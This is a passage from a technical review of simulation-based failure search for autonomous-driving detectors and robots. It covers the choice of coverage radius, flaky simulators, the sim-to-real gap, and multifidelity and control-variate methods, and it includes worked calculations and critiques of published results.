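Several of the same researchers had already worked on failures that are easier to recognise than to define. Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that most failure searches rely on an explicit formula for how bad an outcome is, and that such a formula often overlooks the causes of failures and the differences between them. In their method, an expert gives feedback on test results, and Bayesian inference turns this feedback into a surrogate model of the failures. The search uses this model to look for varied failures with few resource-intensive tests.

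The combined method was tried on robotic manipulation and autonomous driving. The driving examples on the project page come from YOLO in CARLA and include misses, some due to bad lighting and others due to large distance, the same two types scored in the pragmatic curiosity experiment. These examples show that the search can find both types of failure, but individual images can't show how much of a failure region it covered.

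The robot results show more clearly why the cause of a failure matters. Parashar and colleagues tested a learned controller that pushes a T-shaped block with a robot arm, and traced some of its failures to the training data and others to the limits of the arm's joints. In response to one failure, they repaired the controller by supplying better demonstrations, but more demonstrations would not help where the arm can't reach the required position. Similarly, when a pedestrian covers only a few pixels, a sharper camera may help a detector more than extra training images.

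An expert can also guide a search before it has found any failures. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, extended adaptive stress testing with situations that experts consider critical. The standard method needs a probability model of every road user's actions, which may be infeasible to build when those actions depend on one another. With the experts' situations added, the search produced failures with more safety violations in a simulated driving policy. A tester could do something similar for a detector by placing some of the initial tests at low sun and long range. The other initial tests should cover the rest of the parameter space, because experts are most likely to suggest failures they already know about.

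## How do the limits of the simulator and the scores set the detail of the search?

A coverage search needs a radius before it starts, either r over test conditions or δ over outcomes. Malkomes and colleagues argue that nearby tests are redundant because the equipment has limits, such as the accuracy of a simulation or the tolerance of a manufacturing process. Li and colleagues apply the same argument to outcomes, as do Siam and colleagues.

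A manufacturing tolerance sets r because it limits how precisely a manufacturer can produce the conditions x, while the accuracy of a simulation sets δ because it limits how precisely the tester knows the outcome y. A driving simulator puts the sun at exactly the altitude the tester asks for, so a tolerance in x appears only when an engineer uses the map. For example, if a car can measure the sun's altitude only to within a degree, a rule about when it may drive can't be more precise than that.

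A simulation's inaccuracy also has two parts. Random error is the scatter between repeated runs of the same test. If three runs at one condition give miss rates of 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52, the tester learns little from a score of 0.50 at another condition. Systematic error is the same in every run. If the simulator draws dusk too bright, for example, the detector will find pedestrians that it would miss on a real road. Averaging n runs divides random error by √n but leaves systematic error unchanged. A larger radius doesn't correct systematic error either, because it blurs the edge of the failure region without moving it to the right place.

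### How often do repeated runs disagree?

Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 scenarios in CARLA ten times each. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations differed between runs, even though they had ruled out the driving system's own randomness as a cause. In one scenario, the car met another car at a four-way stop. It passed safely in one run, hit the other car in a second and reached a deadlock in a third.

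In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found a higher rate, 43.6%, in a follow-up with a newer version of CARLA and 220 shorter scenarios. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave differing results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

Software testers call a test flaky if repeated runs of it can give different results. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky tests were common across two simulators and five test set-ups, and that they can significantly change the results of a randomised search. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. Such rates are hard to compare, partly because they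 depend on how many times each test is repeated. A scenario with a 5% chance of a collision on each run gives mixed results in 40% of ten-run trials but in only about 10% of two-run trials.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes that may finish in a different order each time as causes of the scatter. The resulting differences in position can be small. Osikowicz and colleagues cite earlier measurements in CARLA that found deviations of centimetres between runs.

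The studies that counted flaky tests all evaluated how a car drove. A small difference in position can grow as the driving system reacts to it, until one run ends in a collision and another doesn't. A test that only scores a detector's output on a fixed route has no such feedback, so its results should vary less between runs. But a shift of a few centimetres changes the image, and a one-pixel shift can be enough to change a detection. None of these studies measured how much a detector's miss rate varies between runs, so a tester would have to measure it.

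A fixed random seed removes only some of the scatter. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish intentional randomness, such as traffic that follows a probabilistic model, from unintentional randomness, and a seed controls only the intentional kind. The fixed seed in Li and colleagues' CARLA experiment makes results easier to reproduce, but the map then applies to only one draw of the random details. Fixing the seed can therefore turn a random error into a systematic one. For example, if that draw gives the pedestrian a dark coat, the detector may appear to fail at sun altitudes where it would find most pedestrians.

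Random error can also mislead the search, because a search that favours high scores will pick some tests that scored high by chance. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search on a single simulator may evolve flaky tests, and says tests should be more reliable when two simulators agree on them.

### When two simulators disagree

Two simulators can disagree about most failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, detailed one. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matches were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. So among the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX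 failed in both.

The paper states that the fast simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply the opposite, so it is unclear which error was more common.

Each simulator ran each scenario only once, so some of the disagreement is random, but much of it must be systematic. For Autoware Mini, the fast simulator supplies the true positions of obstacles instead of lidar data, so it can't reproduce a failure to detect an obstacle. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six searches in the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failure that also occurred in CARLA. Searches in CARLA itself found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests, a difference that no choice of radius would have eliminated.

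### What a smaller radius costs

A simple volume calculation gives the minimum number of tests. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has the volume c_d rᵈ, where c_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) is the volume of a ball of radius 1. (The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions.) N balls cover at most N times this volume, so covering a failure region of volume V takes at least

N ≥ V / (c_d rᵈ)

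tests. In three dimensions c_d is 4.19. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the detector fails in 5% of the parameter space, the minimum is 0.05 / 0.00419, or about 12 tests, at r = 0.1. At r = 0.05 it is about 95. Halving r multiplies the number by 2ᵈ.

The table gives the minimum for the same 5% with different numbers of parameters. The last column assumes 13 minutes per test, the average that *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports for its driving scenarios in CARLA.

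| Parameters | Tests at r = 0.1 | Tests at r = 0.05 | Time at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | 12 | 95 | 21 hours |
| 6 | 9,700 | 620,000 | 15 years |
| 10 | 196 million | 201 billion | 5 million years |

The actual number of tests is higher, because balls can't fill a space without overlapping. In three dimensions, even the most efficient regular arrangement needs 46% more balls, which raises 95 tests to about 140. The number also depends on the shape of the region. Suppose the detector fails whenever the sun is below 4.5 degrees, whatever the braking distances. This region also takes up 5% of the parameter space, but as a slab only 0.05 thick. Most of each ball sticks out of the slab, so at r = 0.1 the minimum is 34 tests instead of 12.

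With many parameters, the budget limits the radius more than the simulator does. Malkomes and colleagues used a radius of 0.08 for a problem with four parameters, 0.25 for one with six and 0.5 for one with nine. If the parameters run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 lowers the six-parameter minimum from 9,700 tests to 40. But each ball then spans half the range of every parameter, which is too coarse to separate dusk from mid-morning.

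For coverage over outcomes, d is the number of scores. With two scores, halving δ multiplies the minimum by only four, even if the scene has ten parameters. However, this calculation assumes that the tester can produce any outcome on demand. Finding the conditions that lead to a given outcome still becomes harder with each added parameter.

### What goes wrong with a bad radius

If the radius r is too large, a search can count a region of failures as covered without testing inside it. Suppose the detector fails within a ball of radius 0.03, which corresponds to 0.3 metres of braking distance and 2.7 degrees of sun altitude. About 350 evenly spaced tests with r = 0.1 cover the whole three-dimensional parameter space, but the chance that one of them lands in the ball is only 4%. In the other 96% of cases, ECI would assign no value to testing there, because nearby passed tests already cover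 it.

Full coverage puts some test within r of the pocket's centre, so it guarantees a test inside the pocket only if r is no larger than the pocket's radius. Full coverage at r = 0.03 takes about 13,000 tests.

If the radius δ is too small, the search returns to near-copies. When the radius is measured over outcomes, the search can also count noise as variety. If repeated runs of one test have a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs will differ by more than 0.02 in 78% of cases, so with δ = 0.02 the search would usually count an exact repeat as a new outcome. With δ = 0.14, it would do so only 5% of the time.

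Shrinking the radius during the search does not by itself avoid either problem, because the tester still has to choose the starting and final values. Diaz and colleagues compared three pairs of these values on a test function that takes little computation and whose true region they could calculate. A tester whose simulator takes a lot of computation does not have the true region to compare against.

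### Unequal scales and scores that move in steps

A single radius fits badly when parameters need different precision. One remedy is to give each parameter its own tolerance tᵢ and measure distance in those units:

d(x, x′)² = Σ ( (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / tᵢ )².

The radius is then 1, and the ball becomes an ellipsoid with volume c_d times the product of the tolerances. For tolerances of half a metre in each braking distance and 2 degrees in sun altitude, covering 5% of the parameter space takes at least 215 tests. With a ball of radius 0.05, which allows 4.5 degrees of sun altitude, it takes at least 95. The same formula works for outcomes, with a tolerance for each score.

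Some scores can take only a few values, like the detector scores in CARLA, which may move in steps of one-sixth. Two different outcomes are then at least 0.167 apart, so a δ below this never merges them, and lowering it further only reduces the credit for each test. With two such scores, δ must be at least 0.118, half the diagonal of a grid square, or the balls will leave gaps between the possible outcomes that no test can fill.

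A score based on six images is also a rough estimate. If the detector misses a pedestrian in half of all possible images of a scene, the share of misses in six independent images has a standard deviation of 0.20. Reducing this to 0.05 takes 100 images, and probably more in practice because images from one drive resemble each other. Repeating the run may not reveal this error, because if the simulator reproduces the same six images each time, the score won't change even if they represent the scene poorly.

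### The radius and the surrogate's length scale

The radius should also fit the surrogate's length scale, which determines how much one test reduces uncertainty about nearby conditions. With a squared-exponential kernel and no noise, the standard deviation at the edge of a test's ball falls to 47% of its original value if r is half the length scale, 80% if r equals the length scale, and 99% if r is twice the length scale. With r at twice the length scale, the search would count conditions near the edge of the ball as covered even though the surrogate's predictions there had barely changed.

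Malkomes and colleagues fix the length scales before the search, so a tester who follows their method can check the ratio of the radius to the length scale in advance. Diaz and colleagues refit the length scales in every round. If new results show that the score varies more sharply than expected, a radius that started at half the length scale may later be twice the length scale.

### Setting the radius from repeated runs

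*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) proposes measuring the largest deviation between repeated runs and comparing it with the variation a tester can tolerate. The following procedure, inferred from the calculations above, extends this idea to r and δ. Nobody appears to have tested it on a detector.

1. Choose about ten conditions across the parameter space and run each ten times. Change the seed between runs if the map should hold for different traffic and pedestrians.
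2. Calculate the variance of the score at each condition, average the variances and take the square root. This is the scatter s.
3. Set δ to 2.8 s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same test differ by more than this only 5% of the time.
4. Use the surrogate to estimate how steeply the score changes with each parameter at its steepest point, and divide δ by that slope. Steps smaller than this are too fine for single runs to distinguish.
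5. Compare these steps with the smallest failure pocket that matters, the surrogate's length scale and the number of tests the budget allows.

Suppose the scatter in the CARLA scene is 0.05, which gives δ = 0.14. At its steepest, the miss rate changes by 0.07 per degree of sun altitude and 0.14 per metre of either braking distance. The smallest useful steps are then 2 degrees and 1 metre. With these as tolerances, covering a failure region that fills 5% of the parameter space takes at least 54 tests, or about 12 hours at 13 minutes each. If the miss rate can be steepest in all three parameters at the same place, changing all three together can shift it √3 times as far. A cautious tester would therefore divide the tolerances by √3, which raises the minimum to about 280 tests.

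The 100 repeated runs would take 22 hours, longer than the faster version of the search. Five runs at each of five conditions would take about 5 hours and be enough to estimate the scatter to within roughly 16%.

Single runs are too noisy for a search for pockets only 1 degree and half a metre in radius. Averaging four runs per condition halves the scatter, and so halves δ and all three tolerances. The search then needs at least 430 conditions with four runs each, or 1,720 runs, which take 16 days. In general, halving the tolerances this way multiplies the number of runs by 4 × 2ᵈ. Repeating only the tests whose scores lie within δ of the failure threshold, where noise is most likely to change the verdict, takes fewer runs.

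The tester can also use the repeated runs to find systematic differences between simulators, by running the same ten conditions ten times each in a second simulator and comparing the averages. With a scatter of 0.05 in both simulators, a difference of more than 0.044 at one condition would arise by chance only 5% of the time. A difference well above that means at least one simulator is inaccurate for that condition, though it doesn't show which.

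## Do failures found in simulation hold for the real system?

Two simulators can agree and still both differ from the road, so only tests on real images show which parts of a simulated failure region are due to the detector rather than the simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and distinguishes two errors. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in the simulator. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than the road, so its tests miss a real failure.

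Testing a detector in simulation can produce both false alarms, where it fails only in simulation, and false confidence, where simulation misses a real failure. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) show a false alarm in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, where a detector that works on real photographs misses even nearby cars in poor computer-generated copies of those photographs. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) gives an example of false confidence, using roadside laser scanners and detectors trained on a digital twin (a simulated copy of a real place). On real recordings, about two in three of the pedestrians these detectors reported with confidence were actually roadside clutter. The twin didn't include that clutter, so testing only in the twin would never have revealed these false positives.

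A simulator that is usually right can still produce a mostly wrong failure map if failures are rare. Suppose a detector fails in 50 of 1,000 real conditions, and the simulator correctly predicts 90% of the failures and 90% of the passes. It then reproduces 45 real failures, misses 5 and adds 95 false alarms, so only 32% of the failures on the map are real. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* found 89% agreement between rendered scenes and 53 recreations in a real car, but this result is hard to interpret without separate figures for failures and passes.

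False alarms are much easier to find than hidden failures. In this example, only about one in three simulated failures is real, so a few real tests would show that most of them are false alarms. The 5 hidden failures are among the 860 conditions that the detector passed in simulation, and a tester who rechecked those conditions at random would need about 170 real tests per hidden failure.

### How large is the gap for detectors?

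Simulated cameras often leave out effects that make real images difficult. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that many simulators built for speed use simplified rendering and an ideal pinhole camera. A pinhole camera has no lens, so it produces no lens flare, which matters in a search for failures when the sun is low.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, measured the gap in detector performance between real and simulated images. They rebuilt recorded drives from two urban districts in South Korea in a digital twin, replacing each vehicle with the most similar model in the simulator's library. They then tested three detectors, all trained on real images, on the original frames, the simulator's renderings, and renderings that a diffusion model (an image generator) had made more realistic. The table gives mean average precision for cars, buses and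 trucks.

| Detector | Real images | Simulator renderings | Enhanced renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors lost about half their accuracy on the plain renderings and recovered 4 to 7 points on the enhanced ones. Part of the loss comes from position errors in the rebuilt vehicles, whose corners were off by 0.57 metres on average. The simulator also changed the detectors' ranking. PETR led DETR3D by 7 points on real images but trailed it by 1.5 on the enhanced renderings, so a tester who compared the two in simulation could have chosen the weaker one.

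Neural rendering reconstructs a scene from recorded camera images instead of building it from hand-made models. *SaLF* (2025) compared a detector's output on real sensor data from 187 highway sequences with its output on neurally rendered copies. With the real detections treated as correct, the detections on the copies scored an average precision of 0.78, where 1 would mean full agreement. The score was 0.74 when an older renderer, UniSim, made the copies. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cautions that such methods still produce artefacts and hallucinated content.

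These renderers seem to make a driving system look worse more often than better. *DecoupleGS* (2026) fed real and rendered images of the same drives to UniAD, a system that plans a car's path from camera images. The minimum time to collision was 3.5 seconds with real images and between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds with images from four neural renderers. An average that is too pessimistic can still hide individual failures. These figures also describe a planner rather than a detector alone.

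The measurements provide little evidence about the conditions in which a detector is most likely to fail. Lim and colleagues used a dataset of daytime driving and did not score pedestrians. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving could reproduce lens flare and spray at the time. Their renderer also treated pedestrians as rigid objects. Even in good daylight, agreement between real and rendered detections fell with distance. Training the detectors further on rendered images narrowed the gap, raising FCOS3D's accuracy on such images by 74%. But this changes the detector, so the map applies to the car only if the car also uses the retrained version.

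A detector may also give the same output for a simulated scene and a real one for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used small image changes that altered a network's output to find which parts of the image the output depended on. They compared real images with synthetic versions from ten image generators. Even when a generator's images led to outputs similar to those for the real images, the networks did not reliably rely on similar parts of the scene. The study covered a steering model and two networks that mark lanes and drivable road. If detectors behave the same way, agreement between simulated and real results at noon is weak evidence that they will agree at dusk, because the features the detector relied on in the simulated scene may be missing from the real one.

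### Splitting a budget between cheap and costly tests

Even an inaccurate simulator can help a tester decide where to run more demanding tests. Researchers call the easier-to-test stand-in the proxy system and the system whose failures matter the target system. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) introduces BAMS, a method developed at Waymo, a self-driving car company. BAMS treats the proxy score as the target score plus an error, and models the target score and the error with separate Gaussian processes. If the two scores differ in a consistent way across similar conditions, the model can learn the difference.

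For each condition, BAMS then calculates the probability p that the detector fails and the doubt about whether it will, p(1 − p). The doubt is 0.25 when p is one-half and zero when p is 0 or 1. For each possible test, BAMS estimates how much the average doubt over all conditions would fall, and divides this by the resources the test requires. In the experiment, a reduced test required 5/32 of the resources of a full one, so it was the better choice whenever it removed more than about 16% as much doubt.

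Sinha and colleagues used 44,911 short segments of recorded driving, each with 32 simulated continuations of a planning system. A segment counted as a failure if the 25th percentile of time to collision across its continuations fell below a limit, which was set so that 1% of segments failed. A full test used all 32 continuations and a reduced test used 5. After running the equivalent of 50 full tests, they used the surrogate's probabilities to draw about 2,250 segments, or 5% of the total. The table shows the percentage of all failures that these segments included.

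| Tests used to train the surrogate | Chosen at random | Chosen by expected drop in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests only | 37% | 39% |
| Cheap and full tests | 46% | 51% |

Drawing the segments at random, without a surrogate, found 5%. BAMS found ten times as many failures, but most of the improvement came from using a surrogate. Including tests that need fewer resources added 9 to 12 percentage points, and choosing tests by their effect on uncertainty added 2 to 5.

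The smaller tests were also unusually good proxies for the full tests, because they used a random selection of the same continuations. Their error was almost entirely random, like the variation between repeated runs. The experiment therefore shows that a search can benefit from noisy tests, but not that it can correct a systematic error in the simulator, such as rendering dusk too bright.

### Correcting the surrogate with proxy scores

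Parashar and colleagues designed their paired-systems method for proxies with systematic errors. It adapts control variates, a statistical technique that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *Sim2Val* to estimate average performance. Suppose a tester has a few real tests, a simulated version of each, and many more simulated tests. If the few are easier than average in the simulator, they were probably also easier than average on the road, so the tester should raise the estimate of real risk. With 138 real intersection events and 781 additional simulated ones, Luo and colleagues cut the variance by 83% when estimating the average distance to the nearest vehicle. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 in that case, but only 0.07 for a walking robot, where the technique barely helped.

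An average over all conditions doesn't show where a system fails, so Parashar and colleagues apply the correction to the neighbourhood of each candidate condition. Their search has six steps:

1. Run a small random set of tests on the target system and fit a surrogate to the results. In most of the experiments this is a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty.
2. Keep the candidates with the most information about new conditions, as defined below.
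3. Around each remaining candidate x, draw n conditions and record both the surrogate's prediction ŷ of the target score and the proxy score s. Draw k more conditions and record only their proxy scores s′.
4. Combine these numbers into a corrected estimate μ_CV(x), and discard the candidates whose estimate is below the failure threshold.
5. Group the remaining candidates into as many clusters as there are tests in a batch, and run the candidate nearest each cluster's centre on the target system.
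6. Refit the surrogate and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The estimate in step 4 is

μ_CV(x) = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − β sᵢ) + (β/k) Σ s′ⱼ

β = k/(k + n) · Cov(ŷ, s) / Var(s).

This β is the average change in the predicted target score per unit change in the proxy score. The factor k/(k + n) reduces it when there are few additional proxy tests. The curiosity weight in pragmatic curiosity is also written β, but it is a different quantity.

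Suppose the surrogate predicts an average miss rate of 0.45 at 10 conditions near dusk. The simulator gives an average of 0.50 at the same 10 conditions and 0.60 at 40 others nearby. If the predicted and simulated miss rates rise together one for one, β is 0.8 and the estimate becomes 0.45 + 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the correction keeps a candidate that the surrogate alone would have rejected.

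Parashar and colleagues prove that this β gives the lowest variance of any estimate of this form. The variance is

Var(μ_CV) = Var(ŷ)/n · (1 − k/(k + n) · ρ²),

where ρ is the local correlation between predicted target scores and proxy scores. With four additional proxy tests for every paired one, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 65%, a correlation of 0.5 by 20%, and a correlation of 0.15 by only 2%.

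The proof covers a narrower correction than the method's purpose suggests. The target scores in the formula are the surrogate's predictions, not real results, and Parashar and colleagues state that the correction does not reduce the surrogate's bias. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that the detector works at dusk, the estimate will on average have the same error. The proof also assumes that both sets of conditions are drawn at random from the same neighbourhood, so their average proxy scores differ only by chance. If the simulator gives a miss rate of 0.9 everywhere in the neighbourhood, the two averages cancel and the estimate stays at the surrogate's value. Real target tests still correct the surrogate in step 6, but the proxy does not contribute to that correction.

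### Information about new conditions

The mutual-information term in step 2 differs from the expected information gain of earlier sections, because it depends only on where the tests lie and not on how uncertain their scores are. The search groups past tests into clusters by their conditions. For a candidate x, let Z be the cluster to which it belongs, with "new" as an additional option, and let R record whether a test at x would extend the tested area. The term is

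I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R).

The chance that x belongs to no existing cluster is 1/(1 + W), where W = Σ exp(−d²/2l²) sums the influence of all clusters. Here d is the distance from x to a cluster's centre, and l is that cluster's spread. R is very likely to be 1 if x is new and far from the tested area, and unlikely to be 1 if x belongs to an existing cluster.

Parashar and colleagues intend this term to favour candidates that lie between clusters or far from all of them. But under these formulas its value drops again at long distances, because Z is then almost certainly "new", which leaves little uncertainty for R to resolve. With one cluster, and R equal to 1 exactly when x is new, the information is 0.37 nats at two spreads from the centre, 0.06 at three and 0.003 at four. The search therefore tends to work outwards from the conditions it has tested. If all its first tests were near noon,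 it might take many batches to reach a separate set of failures at dusk.

The paper's general formula adds the information to the corrected estimate, which would raise the same units problem as in pragmatic curiosity. Using them one after the other avoids this, but the balance between new conditions and likely failures then depends on how many candidates remain after step 2.

### Results on planning and robot tasks

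Parashar and colleagues tried the method on four pairs of systems.

| Task | Proxy system | Target system |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (driving) | Simulation in which other cars follow fixed paths | Simulation in which other cars react |
| SIMPLER (robot arm) | Simulated scene | Simulated scene with a different appearance |
| Quadruped (walking robot) | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
| KITTI (vehicle detection) | Synthetic copies of street images | Recorded real images |

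On nuPlan, with 170 target tests per run, 32% of the method's tests found failures, compared with 27% for BAMS and about 23% for random search. BAMS may have been at a disadvantage because the nuPlan task describes each scenario with 384 numbers, while Sinha and colleagues compressed each driving segment to 12 so that a Gaussian process could handle it.

The proxy did not produce this lead. When Parashar and colleagues removed the proxy scores from the estimate by setting β to zero, the share of failures rose from 32% to 35%. Their coverage measure fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and for the most severe failures from 0.87 to 0.81. Over four runs, the standard deviations were about 0.01 for the share of failures and 0.05 to 0.08 for coverage, so the evidence that the proxy lowered the share of failures is stronger than the evidence that it improved coverage. Close to failures, the correlation between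 proxy scores and predictions was only about 0.15, so by the variance formula the proxy could hardly have helped.

In the robot-arm task, a learned controller had to pick up a can among other objects, and each test had only two outcomes, success or failure. A version of the method without the information term did no better than random search, probably because it kept returning to the few failures in its first ten tests. The full method also found failures in the target scene that a search of the proxy scene alone would have missed, because the arm succeeded in the proxy under the same conditions.

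Only the walking robot involved a physical target system. The robot had to follow speed commands, and a tracking error of 0.7 or more counted as a failure. In 30 tests, about 60% of the method's tests were failures, compared with 50% for BAMS. At an error of 1.0 or more, the shares were 20% and 0%. These differences are uncertain because each method had only two runs. The test setup also contributed to the failures. At high speeds the robot reached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so physical tests can cause false alarms too. The real robot also used its manufacturer's controller, while the simulated one used a different, learned controller, so simulation was not the only difference between them.

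According to the paper's abstract, the method finds up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active methods. On nuPlan, it found about 40% more failures than random search and 20% more than BAMS. On the walking robot, it found about 20% more than BAMS at the basic threshold. The factor of two can therefore apply only to some comparisons, such as those for the robot arm or for severe failures. On nuPlan, the version without proxy data beat the full method, so the 40% gain over random search is not evidence that paired testing helps.

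### Real street images and their synthetic copies

The KITTI experiment comes closest to testing a detector in a car. KITTI is a dataset of real street images, and Virtual KITTI 2 contains synthetic copies in which the camera follows the same path frame by frame. Parashar and colleagues, who do not name the detector, scored each image by how poorly the detections covered the vehicles present. A score of 0.5 counted as a moderate failure and 0.7 as a severe one.

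The experiment compares the full method with versions that lack one or more parts. Failures are given as a share of the tests. Coverage is based on the average squared distance between the failing conditions.

| Version | Moderate failures | Severe failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| No clustering | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| No information term | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
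| No information term or clustering | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Information term alone | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| No proxy, n predictions | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| No proxy, n + k predictions | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

With the information term alone, the search spread the failures most widely but found fewer than half as many as the full method. Without the term, it found 25% to 33% more moderate failures, but they were closer together. The same trade-off exists between one-step active search and ECI. Removing clustering lowers coverage to 0.58 and removing the information term lowers it to 0.60, so the two matter about equally for coverage.

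The differences in the number of severe failures found are too small to interpret. In a search of 100 tests, the best version would have found three severe failures and the worst would have found one.

This coverage measure also differs from the volume that ECI maximises, because it increases with the distance between failures even if the search found none in between. Suppose a detector fails at every sun altitude, scaled from 0 to 1. Ten tests split between the two ends would score 0.56 and ten evenly spaced tests only 0.23, although the evenly spaced tests would cover far more of the failure region at any small radius. A coverage of 0.78 therefore shows that the failures lay far apart, but not what share of the failure region the search found.

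The proxy appears to have helped on KITTI, where the correlation between proxy scores and predictions was about 0.5. The full method found 0.24 moderate failures per test, against 0.14 for a version that replaced the proxy scores with an equal number of additional predictions from the surrogate. The paper describes this as nearly 70% higher coverage of failure modes, but the 70% matches the increase in the number of failures found. Coverage was 0.78 with the proxy and 0.79 without it. The surrogate recognised a larger share of the failures with the proxy (0.49) than without it (0.18).

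Parashar and colleagues say the proxy helps because it can reflect influences on the target that the test conditions leave out. For example, if a parked van hides a car in both the real image and its copy, the proxy score will show the effect even though the test conditions don't include the van. This explanation is plausible, but the proof about variance does not cover it. Chance may also have contributed to the improvement. Without the proxy, giving the search more predictions should have made its estimates steadier, yet the share of failures fell from 0.17 to 0.14. If that drop is random, differences of 0.03 between versions can arise by chance, and the proxy's lead of 0.07 to 0.10 is only two to three times as large.

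The experiment also used images that were already recorded and labelled, so it avoided the most expensive part of real testing. The search could choose only among existing frames, so it could not test a lower sun or a more distant pedestrian. To check a failure region that CARLA predicts at dusk, a tester would have to record real drives at dusk and rebuild them in the simulator, as Lim and colleagues did with daytime drives.

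## When does targeted search beat random search and information-seeking designs?

Targeted search is worth its added complexity when it saves enough testing time. The simplest alternative is random search, which draws each test condition independently of earlier results. It needs no surrogate model, and a tester can predict how well it will do with a short calculation.

### What random search achieves

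If the detector fails in a share p of the parameter space, one random test misses the failure region with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a region that fills 1% of the space, a tester needs about 298 tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the 1% consists of five separate pockets of equal size, hitting all five with the same confidence takes about 2,290 tests.

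Covering the failure region takes even more tests. Let v be the share of the parameter space inside one coverage neighbourhood. After n random tests, a point well inside the failure region is still uncovered with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, so the tests cover on average a share 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ of the region. With three parameters scaled from 0 to 1 and r = 0.05, v is 0.00052, and covering 95% of the region takes about 5,700 tests. This number doesn't depend on p, because random search covers failing and passing conditions at the same rate.

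An evenly spaced design would cover the whole parameter space with about 2,800 tests. If the tester already knew which 1% of the space contained the failures, about 28 tests would cover it. A targeted search can therefore reduce the number of tests by a factor of at most about 1/p, where p is the fraction of the space in which the detector fails. The limit is about 100 here, and the actual reduction is smaller because finding the region also takes tests. When the detector fails in a fifth of the space, the limit is about 5.

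Random search can finish sooner even when it needs more tests, because it can use any number of machines at once. With 100 machines and 13 minutes per test, 5,000 random tests take about 11 hours, while a search that needs only 500 tests but runs them one at a time takes four and a half days. Random search also has no surrogate, so wrong predictions can't steer it away from a pocket of failures.

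Random search also gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p. If 3 of 298 random tests fail, the estimate is 1.0% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If none fail, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. The share of failures in a targeted search is not an unbiased estimate of p, because the search concentrates on conditions where failures are likely.

### Large savings on test functions

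Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMBDA*, report some of the largest savings over random search. Their method, LAMBDA, looks for all conditions whose risk score exceeds a threshold. Instead of a Gaussian process over the whole space, it uses a partition:

1. Run a set of evenly spread initial tests.
2. Sort the results into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and fit a straight boundary between them. Split each part again in the same way until it holds few tests.
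3. Score every part of the partition, as described below.
4. Run new tests in several of the highest-scoring parts at once.
5. Add the results, rebuild the partition from time to time, and repeat.

The score of a part B is

Σ w(x) f(x) + c · log( ρ / ρ_B ).

The first term is a weighted average of the risk scores in B, with less weight for tests that have many close neighbours. In the second term, ρ is the average density of tests over the whole space and ρ_B is the density inside B. A thinly tested part therefore gets a bonus and a crowded one a penalty, and the constant c sets the weight of this term. An earlier method, LaMCTS, based the bonus on the number of tests in each part, so a large part with six tests got the same bonus as a small one with six, and the search tended to stay near the first peak it found.

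Wu and colleagues measure success by the map that the tests produce. They interpolate between the results, use the interpolation to label a fine grid of points as failing or passing, and compare the labels with the truth. If R is the share of failing points that the map finds and P is the share of its reported failures that are real, the measure is

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R).

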